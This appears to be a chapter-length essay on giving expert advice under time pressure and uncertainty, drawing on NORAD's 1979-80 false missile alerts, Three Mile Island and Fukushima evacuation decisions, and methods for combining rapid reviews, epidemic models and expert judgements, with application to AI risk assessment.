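On 9 November 1979 a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system. Brown's report to Carter, which accompanies Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), describes what followed. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, and its staff could not immediately tell that they were not real. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong, because they also had data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected nothing.

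Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time until NORAD's assessment as eight minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Kimball (2019) wrote that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown's report is the better evidence because it dates from within two weeks of the event, even though he had a reason to reassure the president.

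Carter was not reassured by the report. *National Security Policy*, a collection of government records from the Office of the Historian, includes the note he wrote on it: "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately." Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that nobody could tell from the explanation what had happened.

Nobody ever fully explained the failure. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce it, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. This was a sensible response because it keeps test data away from the live system, whatever the cause was.

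Brown had told Carter in November that a new rule "eliminated" the chance of a repeat because nobody could connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. But on 5 and 6 March 1980, before the centre opened, test data twice passed as real again. In the second case, an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. Neither error led to any military reaction, because a general was monitoring each test and all users had received 72 hours' notice of the second.

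### June 1980: a faulty component

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, whose screens showed none. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, gives the later figures. After six minutes SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles from Soviet territory. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

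The officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts' data showed different attacks.

The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD checked its lines to the other posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own display got its data by another route, and its staff couldn't see what they were sending. The design was also at fault, because a message that tests a line doesn't need to look like an attack warning.

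The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But standing procedures also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff when such a conference was called. The command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

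NORAD installed a program to catch the error, then ran the system in the same configuration to find the error's source. On 6 June the error came back, the program failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately declared "no confidence" in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

NORAD then changed the line checks to ordinary test messages and added a display of everything it sent out. The command posts kept a voice line open so that they could identify false displays quickly. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bombers on any sign of attack. SAC changed the procedure so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors.

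That last change raised the threshold for an alert. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, had defended the lower one because bombers had to get ready on any warning, however unlikely it might later prove, or an attack could destroy them on the ground. Crews can shut down engines again, so even a 1% chance of attack may justify starting them. Retaliation needs far stronger evidence because nobody can recall a missile. But Brown also worried that repeated false alarms from a low threshold would lead people to ignore a real one.

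### How close the alarms came

Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour of the call fits the June date, but Gates blamed the alarm on exercise tapes, which fits November.

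Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country at all close to nuclear war. GAO (1985) told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The evidence supports the senators on retaliation, because no bomber took off in June and nobody called a missile attack conference. But the random 2s in June were easy to recognise as an error. The November simulation was harder to recognise because it looked realistic, though the direct lines from the sensors showed that it was false too. None of these alarms came during a crisis, when officers would have had more reason to believe what they saw on their screens.

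In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, the sensors themselves were wrong. According to Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, satellites reported five American missiles. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from clouds set off the satellites' sensors. The story rests mainly on what Petrov and other retired officers said years later, so its details are less certain than those of the American alarms.

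### Where prepared answers stop working

The American staff could answer in minutes because they knew the question, had agreed thresholds for each step, and practised constantly. In the first half of 1980 they held about 12 routine conferences a day, some of them about real launches. In March 1980 the possible impact area of a Soviet test missile included the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the resulting conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in the Soviet Far East.

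The system also separated advice from action. NORAD judged whether an attack was under way, while SAC controlled the bombers. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the two jobs separate because they involve different considerations and would both have to be done at a moment of extreme pressure. Nobody they asked disagreed, though they found little formal study of the question. Another argument for the separation is that a commander whose bombers may not survive on the ground has a reason to read an unclear signal as an attack.

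Prepared answers are much less useful for an event that nobody foresaw. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" on 3 June after the officers recognised the data as false. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began amid false data, and whether checklists could cover every case. In October 1979 the duty officer avoided a needless call to Brzezinski and Brown only by departing from the procedure. A nuclear bomb hidden on a cargo ship would not have triggered even the first conference, because no sensor in the system was designed to detect one. Thresholds agreed in advance for AI models have the same limit, since they cover only the dangers that someone has thought to test for. Reactor accident teams also prepare for a known kind of emergency, but they may have to advise on evacuation before anyone knows what has happened inside the reactor.

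## Reactor accidents and advice on missing data

When a nuclear reactor loses its cooling, the fuel overheats and radioactive material may escape. Officials must then decide whether people nearby should carry on as normal, stay indoors or leave. The emergency team that advises them estimates the state of the core, how much material could get out and where the wind would take it. The team may have hours rather than minutes, but it can't look inside the reactor, and the accident may have knocked out many of the instruments.

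People can misjudge an accident even when their instruments work. On 28 March 1979, the first day of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators heard a thud and a chart recorder showed a jump in pressure. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, recounts in its *Account of the Accident* that staff blamed a ventilation damper for the noise and the instrument for the reading. In fact, hydrogen had exploded inside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, and nobody realised this until late the next day. On the afternoon of the 28th, an inspector from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told reporters that the danger was over for people off the site. That evening, although nothing inside the plant had changed since then, a test of the cooling water showed far more damage to the core than inspectors had expected.

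### From an assumed release to a dose

The NRC's work on Fukushima is an example of using guesses about a reactor to advise the people around it. The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and on 16 March the NRC recommended that Americans within 50 miles (80 km) leave. In a letter to Senator Jim Webb three months later, NRC (2011) listed the assumptions in the two computer calculations that informed this advice.

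| Step | Calculation of 15 March | Calculation of 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Unit 2's core loses its water | About a third of the cores of units 2 and 3, and all the fuel in unit 4's storage pool |
| Barriers | Containment fails completely, nothing filters the release | The same |
| Release | 170 million curies over 10 hours | 210 million curies over 15 hours |
| Weather | Lighter winds, light rain | Stronger winds, no rain |
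| Highest dose at 10 miles | 95 rem | 14 rem |
| Highest dose at 50 miles | 8.1 rem | 9.9 rem |

A curie measures how radioactive a quantity of material is, and a rem measures the dose a person receives. American guidelines call for protective action if the dose could exceed 1 rem to the whole body or 5 rem to the thyroid, the gland that absorbs radioactive iodine. The average American receives 0.62 rem a year from natural and man-made sources, according to the NRC (2011) press release announcing the 50-mile advice.

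For material that people breathe in, the chain is a multiplication:

dose = amount released × fraction a person inhales × dose per curie inhaled

The thyroid dose from inhaling a given amount of iodine-131 is well known. An adult reaches the 5-rem threshold by inhaling less than five millionths of a curie. How much iodine-131 escapes and how much the air dilutes it are uncertain. The first calculation assumed that 19 million curies would escape.

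The weather can matter more than the size of the release. The second release was about a quarter larger than the first, but the dose at 10 miles was only a seventh as high. The NRC attributed the lower dose to stronger dispersion and two extra days of radioactive decay.

The assumption about the containment matters even more. The reactor's design allowed for a leak of about half a percent a day, but the calculation was based on total failure of the containment. For the same weather and mix of substances, the dose is proportional to the release, so an eighth of the assumed release would have lowered the first calculation's dose at 50 miles to the 1-rem threshold.

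The figures also omit information a decision-maker would want. They give the highest dose at each distance, regardless of wind direction. In the second calculation, the forecast wind blew from the northwest, so most of the plume would have gone out over the Pacific. Both calculations stopped at 50 miles, where the dose was still eight to ten times the threshold, so the NRC's own assumptions would have justified a larger zone.

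How people receive the dose affects whether they should shelter or evacuate. In the first calculation, about four-fifths of the dose at 50 miles came from spending four days near contaminated ground. People could have avoided much of it by staying indoors while the plume passed and leaving afterwards. In the second, about three-quarters came from breathing the plume, so leaving afterwards would have helped much less.

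### A reading from the wrong place

At Three Mile Island, a radiation reading reported without its location nearly led to an evacuation. Early on Friday 30 March 1979, a supervisor moved radioactive gas between tanks, and some leaked out. A helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem (1.2 rem) an hour, 130 feet above the plant's vent stack.

Staff at NRC headquarters had heard, wrongly, that the plant's waste gas tanks were full. Lake Barrett, a section leader, calculated that people on the ground would receive 1,200 millirem an hour if the tanks' relief valves opened. Within about 15 seconds, someone in the room reported the reading from the plant.

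The match seemed to confirm the calculation. Nobody checked whether the reading came from the air or the ground, or from inside or outside the site. Harold Denton, who headed reactor regulation at the NRC, told a colleague to advise the state to evacuate people. The colleague apparently chose the distance, 10 miles downwind, on his own.

Thomas Gerusky, the state's radiation chief, phoned an NRC official at the plant and then went to argue against the evacuation in person. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, soon told Governor Richard Thornburgh that it was unnecessary, and later apologised. Around midday, Thornburgh advised only pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave. Hendrie had said he would get his own family out in that situation "because we don't know what is going to happen".

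### The hydrogen bubble

The NRC also worried about a bubble of gas at the top of the reactor. Hot steam had reacted with the zirconium tubes that held the fuel, producing hydrogen. Hydrogen can't burn without oxygen, but radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. On Friday evening Hendrie asked Roger Mattson, the NRC's director of systems safety, to find out how fast oxygen was forming and whether the bubble could explode.

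By Saturday afternoon Mattson had estimates from four independent sources, who disagreed about the rate but all expected the mixture to take several days to become combustible. That night his consultants told him that it was already on the threshold of combustibility. On Sunday morning, Mattson and several NRC commissioners agreed that the bubble contained 5% oxygen, enough to burn, and was gaining about one percentage point a day. It would need 11% to detonate, which at that rate was still six days away, and it would not catch fire by itself below 900°F.

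But the estimates had left out a chemical reaction. Reactors of this type normally run with some hydrogen in the cooling water. The hydrogen combines with the oxygen that radiation frees to form water, so the oxygen doesn't build up. Victor Stello, Denton's second-in-command at the plant, explained this to Denton on Sunday morning. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed the reactor, had reached the same conclusion, which the NRC received on Thursday night. Mattson said it never reached him. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the NRC had ignored correct information from the company and from some of its own staff.

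Four sources can be independent of each other and still share a mistaken assumption. Hendrie made this more likely by asking how fast oxygen was forming, which assumed that it was building up. He could have first asked whether oxygen was accumulating.

Mattson and Stello had not spoken since Friday morning. They met in an airport hangar minutes before President Carter landed at 1 p.m. on Sunday. National laboratories and navy reactor specialists supported Mattson. Stello said they were wrong but couldn't prove it yet. Denton told Carter about the uncertainty. The staff then phoned more experts, including the reactor makers Westinghouse and General Electric, and by 3 p.m. those at the plant were convinced that the bubble would not explode.

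Shortly before 4 p.m., three commissioners at headquarters who had not yet heard this suggested evacuating people within 2 miles unless the experts at the plant had better information. Hendrie replied that there was no problem. The commissioners were right to include the condition, because it let Hendrie know what would make the evacuation unnecessary.

The public heard much less about the dispute. On Saturday afternoon Hendrie told reporters that people up to 10 or 20 miles away might have to leave if engineers tried to force the bubble out. That evening the Associated Press reported that NRC officials feared it might explode by itself, perhaps within two days. Denton then told a press conference that there was "no near-term danger at all". He also said, falsely, that there was no disagreement with headquarters. He could have said that the NRC's experts disagreed and were consulting others.

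By late Sunday afternoon the NRC knew there was no danger of an explosion, but it told neither the public nor Thornburgh that it had miscalculated. On Monday Denton said only that the assumed rate of oxygen production had been "too conservative", which made the mistake sound like caution. Mattson later explained that officials had wanted "some wiggle room in order to preserve credibility". The Kemeny Commission found that the public never really learned that the fear had been groundless, partly because the NRC didn't tell them.

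### Fifty miles from Fukushima

In 2011, American and British advisers began with different questions. The NRC considered how far Americans should stay from the Fukushima plant. Britain's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, had to say whether Britons should leave Japan and whether the British embassy in Tokyo, more than 200 km from the plant, should close. He recalled in BCCJ Acumen's *BCCJ Event June 2011* (2011) that he had "almost no information".

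SAGE met on Sunday 13 March. *JB's advice about Fukushima* (Thomas, 2013) quotes the minutes, in which SAGE acknowledged that its information came from websites and international organisations, not directly from the Japanese authorities. SAGE thought it most likely that cooling would continue and emissions would stay fairly modest. In its reasonable worst case, cooling failed, a reactor vessel burst, and an explosion threw radioactive material up to 500 metres. Wind and rain then brought a "very limited" amount to Tokyo. SAGE concluded unanimously that nobody needed to leave the Tokyo area, since people could shelter indoors while the plume passed.

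The quoted minutes give no dose for Tokyo. SAGE relied partly on the Chernobyl accident of 1986, after which the authorities evacuated people within 30 km. It knew of no evidence that a larger zone would have significantly reduced the health effects of direct exposure. The NRC uses a different standard, which calls for action at a projected dose of 1 rem, less than two years of ordinary exposure. Two teams with the same forecast could therefore have set different evacuation boundaries.

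SAGE also dismissed three of the six reactors as no threat because they were out of service for maintenance. One was unit 4, whose fuel was in a storage pool outside the containment.

By 16 March, NRC staff believed that the pool had lost its water and that its walls had "crumbled", according to The Japan Times' *Transcripts sketch out NRC's 3/11 confusion* (2012). Bloomberg's *Wider U.S. Evacuation at Fukushima Supported in NRC Transcripts* reports that Bill Borchardt, the agency's top manager, told its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, that "we would go out to 50 miles" if this happened in the United States.

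A day earlier, the NRC had still said that Japan's measures matched what it would suggest itself. ENEWSPF's *Nuclear Regulatory Analysis Continues to Support Japan’s Protective Actions* (2011) describes these measures as evacuation to 20 km and shelter to 30 km. The NRC's first calculation, which gave 8.1 rem at 50 miles, dates from the early hours of that same day, so the calculation alone had not changed the advice. The NRC's view of the plant changed overnight, partly because of the pool.

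Japanese officials denied that the pool was dry. The NRC's team in Tokyo had trouble getting information from Tepco, the plant's operator. In NRC's *Japan's Fukushima Daiichi ET Audio File* (2011), a transcript of calls on 18 March, team member Chuck Casto discusses a media report that a video had confirmed there was water in the pool. Casto had seen the video and said it "doesn't confirm anything". Three months later, according to Atomic Insights' *NRC Professional Staff Brief*, American officials concluded from newly obtained video that the pool had probably never gone dry.

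In the letter to Webb, Jaczko defended the 50 miles by pointing out that three reactor cores had suffered significant damage, and that Japan had raised its estimate of the release and taken action well beyond the first 12 miles. Radiation measurements also gave some support to a larger zone than Japan's, according to Government Executive's *Japanese radiation levels could have triggered larger evacuation area under U.S. guidelines* (2011). This evidence supports going beyond 12 miles, but not 50 miles in particular. Jaczko also acknowledged in the letter that the calculations had assumed a large, quick release, whereas the real one was slow and long-lasting.

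The two governments' advice soon became more alike. On 17 March Britain told its citizens to consider leaving Tokyo and adopted the 80 km zone. In Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*, Beddington explained that the larger zone was a precaution because of the fuel pools. He said the advice about Tokyo was due to disrupted transport and supplies, not radiation, though anyone who had read only "consider leaving" could easily have assumed radiation was the reason.

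Wright (2011), in *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor*, reported that events had overtaken Beddington's worst case within 24 hours of a Cabinet briefing, and that this delayed advice to leave. The criticism is fair for the plant, where SAGE had missed the danger from unit 4. It is weaker for Tokyo, because SAGE reassessed the risk there assuming a much larger release and still saw no need to evacuate. No sudden release of that size took place, so this conclusion was not tested.

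### The reasonable worst case

A reasonable worst case is a planning scenario that helps officials decide how many beds, tablets or vehicles to have ready. According to domain-b's *UK was set for ‘worst case scenario’ at Fukushima* (2011), Britain planned for a release larger than Chernobyl's. The government used this scenario to plan supplies of iodine tablets for Britons in Japan and radiation checks on passengers arriving home. Such preparations can be worthwhile even if the scenario is unlikely, because unused tablets do little harm.

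A reasonable worst case is less likely than any one of its parts, because it requires several unlucky events to happen together. Suppose a large release has a 10% chance, and the wind and rain would carry it to Tokyo on 10% of days. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 1%. The quoted SAGE minutes give no probability for their worst case, so a minister could not tell from them whether the risk was 1% or 20%.

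Readers who get only the worst number tend to treat it as a prediction. In July 2009, England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, said the health service was planning for up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu. He said this was not a prediction (Laurance, 2009, *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*). StrategicRISK's *But British public told not to panic* still called it "the forecasted death toll", even though the same sentence said the figure was for planning. By the end of the pandemic, 460 people had died, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*.

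The House of Commons science committee examined this episode in an inquiry into scientific advice in emergencies. It published its report on 2 March 2011, nine days before the Japanese earthquake, according to UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011). The committee found that the 65,000 figure had helped emergency planners but led to sensationalised reporting. It also criticised the government for often seeking scientific advice only after an emergency had begun. When MPs debated the report that September, the committee's chair said the concept was hard to convey to the public, as Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011) records.

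People can also mistake a reasonable worst case for the worst possible case. Describing SAGE's first scenario to Britons in Japan, Beddington said "we don't think anything worse is going to happen", according to World Nuclear News' *UK advisor reassures on contamination fears*. At its next meeting, SAGE considered an "enhanced" case in which three cores and the equivalent of six more in the fuel pools released material. On 18 March Beddington told Britons that it was "not sensible" to consider all the reactors and pools failing together with the wind towards Tokyo, although SAGE had already considered a very similar case.

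What counts as reasonable is therefore a judgement, and it can change as news arrives. Advisers should say what they left out and what would make them include it. For example, a British pandemic planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry warns that a pandemic could be significantly more serious than its reasonable worst case.

British agencies have since set up a joint modelling service for radioactive releases. According to the Met Office's *10-years of radiological incident response developments since the Fukushima Daiichi accident*, the service gives SAGE an agreed assessment of both the most likely release and the reasonable worst case. Publishing the two together would make it harder to mistake one for the other.

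### The harm of an unnecessary evacuation

A radiation dose can't be undone, so advisers have good reason to err towards caution when they can't tell what is happening inside the reactor. But evacuation is dangerous too. Thornburgh told the Kemeny Commission that moving elderly people, intensive care patients and babies in incubators would cause deaths and injuries, as would the extra traffic.

The harm from an evacuation grows quickly with its radius. About 25,000 people lived within 5 miles of Three Mile Island, an area with no hospitals. A plan to evacuate everyone within 20 miles had to cover 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison.

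An invented example shows how officials could compare the risks. Suppose that evacuating the 20-mile zone would kill 20 people, and that a large release would kill 400 if everyone stayed. Evacuating beforehand would save nearly all of those 400, so it saves lives on average if the chance of a release is above 5% (20 divided by 400). If a release would probably come with a day's warning, officials can wait even when the chance is somewhat above 5%, and use the time to prepare buses and hospitals. They can also evacuate the people most at risk first, as Thornburgh did.

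The calculation goes wrong if the advisers have already added caution. The NRC's calculations for Fukushima assumed severe fuel damage and a complete failure of containment, and the agency then applied a low dose threshold. Each choice is defensible, but an official who receives only the final distance can't tell how cautious it is and may add a further margin. It is better for advisers to give their best estimate and the range around it, and to leave the safety margin to the official, who also has to consider the hospitals. The official still needs a probability, and on the morning of 1 April 1979 Mattson and Stello would have given very different ones.

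## Combining studies, models and expert judgements quickly

Advisers usually have more than the two opposing opinions Denton had on the hydrogen bubble. They may have access to published studies, results from several computer models and a panel of specialists. Established methods can turn each of these into one answer in weeks, days or even hours, but all of the methods discard information, including some that a minister may need.

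### What a rapid review leaves out

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every relevant study on a question, judge the quality of each and combine the results. This can take up to 24 months, according to *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews*, whereas a rapid review takes a few weeks to a few months. Rapid reviews have no standard definition, but reviewers mostly save time on searching, checking quality and combining results, which are the slowest steps. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) simulated such shortcuts on 2,512 medical reviews: searching only one database, ignoring older papers, leaving out small trials and using only the largest trial.

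Direct comparisons of rapid and fuller reviews have mostly found the same conclusions. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* lists a comparison of 21 decisions on new medicines and technologies. Scotland's medicines body, which used rapid reviews, and NICE, which does fuller reviews for England, reached similar verdicts in 20 of them. In another comparison, reported in *A scoping review of rapid review methods*, one of six rapid reviews had a different conclusion from its final peer-reviewed version. A rapid review can also reach the same conclusion with less certainty. In *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, rapid reviews of two cancer topics matched the full reviews, but on one topic the reviewers would have been less sure of their conclusion.

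In at least one case, a rapid review and a systematic review directly contradicted each other. The rapid review concluded that potato peel was an effective treatment for burns, and the systematic review, by another group, concluded that it was not, although their searches covered the same dates.

These results are only mildly reassuring. *What are the best methodologies for rapid reviews of the research evidence* calls the research on this question extremely limited. Some of the comparisons involve different organisations, so disagreements may come from their judgement rather than the shortcuts. The comparisons are also about health, where researchers have large databases of trials to search.

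A two-year review of evidence on AI would mostly describe models that developers had already replaced, so a rapid review is usually the only useful kind. Advisers should report where they searched and what they skipped, because a minister in a hurry may take "we found no evidence in two days" to mean "there is no evidence", which is a much stronger claim.

AI tools can shorten the work further. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* describes a British test from early 2024, in which two researchers separately reviewed how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity. The researcher who used AI tools took 23% less time but produced a weaker first draft. Revising it took 27.5 hours, compared with 18.25 for the other draft, according to PublicTechnology's *government reveals ai vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025). Only 4 of the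 38 references appeared in both reviews, but two of the three conclusions in each were similar.

The small overlap is more worrying than the extra editing, because it suggests that each researcher missed much of what the other considered relevant. But this was only one pair of reviews, and the AI models of early 2024 are long out of date. A later paper, *HUMAN, AI, OR BOTH?*, compared human, mixed and AI-only screening of 4,252 records and concluded that AI can reduce the work, but that people still need to look for relevant papers it has wrongly excluded.

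### How SPI-M-O combined its models

Each week the teams in SPI-M-O, SAGE's modelling group, had to agree on one range for R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows if R is above 1. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group produced this range with the UK Health Security Agency from 2021.

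Each team submitted a central estimate and a range around it. Agency staff combined them with a random-effects model, a standard statistical method that allows for differences in how the teams built their models:

team's estimate = shared value + effect of the model's design + statistical error

The result was a range for the shared value, which they rounded outwards to one decimal place. The modellers then met to explain their figures. They could exclude a model only for a clear error or for behaviour that made no epidemiological sense, which kept them from dropping a result just because it was unwelcome. A second meeting, which officials also attended, approved the final figure.

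All models had equal weight. Statisticians often give more weight to estimates with narrower ranges, but Manley and colleagues considered this unsuitable because a narrower range is not necessarily more accurate.

The group also projected hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths four to six weeks ahead. For these it needed at least three models, and it averaged their whole probability distributions:

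combined probability of an outcome = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability that the first model assigns to the outcome, and so on for all n models. This method keeps the teams' disagreement visible. Suppose that half the models project 800 to 1,000 admissions a day and half project 1,400 to 1,600. The combined range is then about 800 to 1,600, so ministers using it would rightly prepare for either outcome. But none of the models projects 1,200, the middle of that range.

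### How well the combined projections did

*Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) compared the projections from November 2021 to December 2022 with what happened. Its score adds the width of a projected range to a penalty for missing the outcome, so lower is better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the size of the miss. If 1,300 people are admitted, a team that projected 1,000 to 1,200 scores 200 + 20 × 100 = 2,200. A team that projected 800 to 1,400 has no penalty and scores 600.

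No single model consistently beat the combination. For hospital admissions, the combination had a better median score than all but one of the models, and its worst score was better than any model's worst. In two periods of 2022, its error, measured on a proportional scale, was nearly half that of the worst models.

The combined ranges for admissions were also better calibrated overall than any single model's, meaning that their 90% ranges came closer to containing the outcome 90% of the time. They were closest for forecasts about a week ahead. The models with the narrowest ranges for admissions missed the outcome most often. For deaths, the combined ranges were too wide, with the 50% and 90% ranges containing the outcome more than 50% and 90% of the time.

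The combined projections were least accurate around the peaks of the epidemic, when ministers most needed them. The highest error for admissions was in the projection of 5 January 2022, just after the first Omicron wave had peaked at about 2,040 admissions a day. The modellers had at least recognised the difficulty and projected only two weeks ahead.

All the models also tended to predict too many admissions, a shared error that averaging can't remove. The modellers published only the combined estimate, but they gave policymakers the separate results and discussed them every week.

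### Collecting expert judgements

A panel that talks until it agrees can reach a wrong answer, because the most senior or confident member may sway the rest. Structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining estimates, is meant to prevent this.

In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous estimates with their reasons. The organisers send everyone a summary of both, and the experts revise their estimates. Three rounds typically take three to four months (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026), which is too slow for a decision about a model release.

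The IDEA protocol is a faster version. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts it to AI:

1. Each expert privately gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the truth lies between the two limits.
2. The experts compare answers and discuss them.
3. Each privately gives a second estimate.
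4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The experts use the discussion to share evidence and to check whether they understand the question the same way. Unlike SAGE's members, they don't have to reach a consensus.

The simplest way to combine the estimates is to give each expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers need questions from the same field whose answers they know but the experts don't. An AI institute could use results from its own unpublished evaluations, for example by asking what share of a set of hacking tasks an earlier model had solved. Each expert then gets a weight:

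weight = C × I if C is at or above a cutoff, otherwise 0

C is the calibration score, which is high if the true answers fell within the expert's ranges about as often as they should have. I is the information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The organisers divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. If one expert has C = 0.5 and I = 1, and another has C = 0.01 and I = 2, multiplying C by I gives 0.5 and 0.02. The first expert gets 96% of the weight, despite giving wider ranges.

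### Does weighting beat a plain average?

The best-known evidence for weighting comes from Cooke and Louis Goossens, who found that performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they used the same test questions and scoring formula to set the weights and to judge the results. Judging the results this way favours performance weights.

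Another objection is that a few test questions can't show who is well calibrated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who estimated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements and considered ten test questions too few.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) avoids the first problem by using 20 test questions to weight eight simulated experts and 40 new questions to score the weights. When the cutoff for excluding low-scoring experts was chosen to give the best score on the test questions, one or two experts got almost all the weight, and the result was little or no better than a plain average. Without a cutoff, weighting reduced the error by 13% to 19%. The panel included some clearly worse experts, so there was something for the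 weights to correct.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports the same pattern when the experts are AI models. Plain averages were competitive when all the models were strong, and weighting helped when some were unreliable.

A plain average of the experts' judgements is a sensible default for a small panel of well-chosen specialists. Weighting experts by their scores on test questions is worthwhile if the panel is uneven and someone has already written the questions, since nobody will have time to write good ones the night before a release. Organisers should be suspicious of a score cutoff that leaves only one or two experts.

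### Three experts and three averages

Suppose a minister asks how likely it is that criminals will use a new model in a serious attack within a month. Three experts say 10%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 30% and the median, the middle answer, is 20%.

A third method pools the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the three experts' odds are 0.11, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.35, which converts back to a probability of 26% (0.35 divided by 1.35).

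The table shows how each result changes if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Method | 10%, 20%, 60% | 0.1%, 20%, 60% | 10%, 20%, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 27% | 42% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pooled odds | 26% | 7% | 45% |

The mean doesn't show the disagreement, since three experts who all said 30% would produce the same figure. The median doesn't reflect how worried the third expert is. Pooled odds give a lot of influence to anyone who is nearly certain, so one overconfident estimate of 0.1% cuts the result from 26% to 7%.

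But the choice of average changes the original answer by only ten percentage points, and the third expert's reasons could change it much more. If she has seen a test in which the model broke into a well-defended network, the others may raise their estimates to around 60% when they hear about it. If she thought the question was about the next year, her estimate no longer counts, and the other two average 15%. The chair should therefore ask for her reasons before anyone calculates an average. If the disagreement remains, the minister should get all three estimates and the reason for the gap.

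### What panels have said about AI risk

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each question. Of the 20 experts they invited, seven answered in full. The experts estimated how likely a cybercrime group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI model that could solve a given hacking puzzle but nothing harder. Without AI, the chance was 25%.

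For the easiest puzzle, one expert initially said 75% while the others said 25% to 35%. After five minutes of discussion, this expert lowered their answer to 30%. The organisers later excluded two experts for misunderstanding the question.

The experts still disagreed about the hardest puzzle after discussion. Three gave final answers of 70%, 70% and 75%, and thought an AI able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other two both answered 38%, and thought the puzzles were too neat to resemble real malware development. The mean, 58%, is more than ten points from every answer. A minister would learn more than from the mean if told that the experts disagreed about what the test measured, and that a study of people attempting realistic attacks with and without AI could help settle the question.

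Another weakness of the short format was that the two groups worked separately, so neither heard the other's best argument. Bringing them together for ten minutes at the end would have been an easy improvement.

A larger exercise, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), took much longer. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part in two rounds with a discussion in between. For one type of ransomware attack, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, which takes weeks or months. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Murray and colleagues advised against using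 the exact numbers for decisions.

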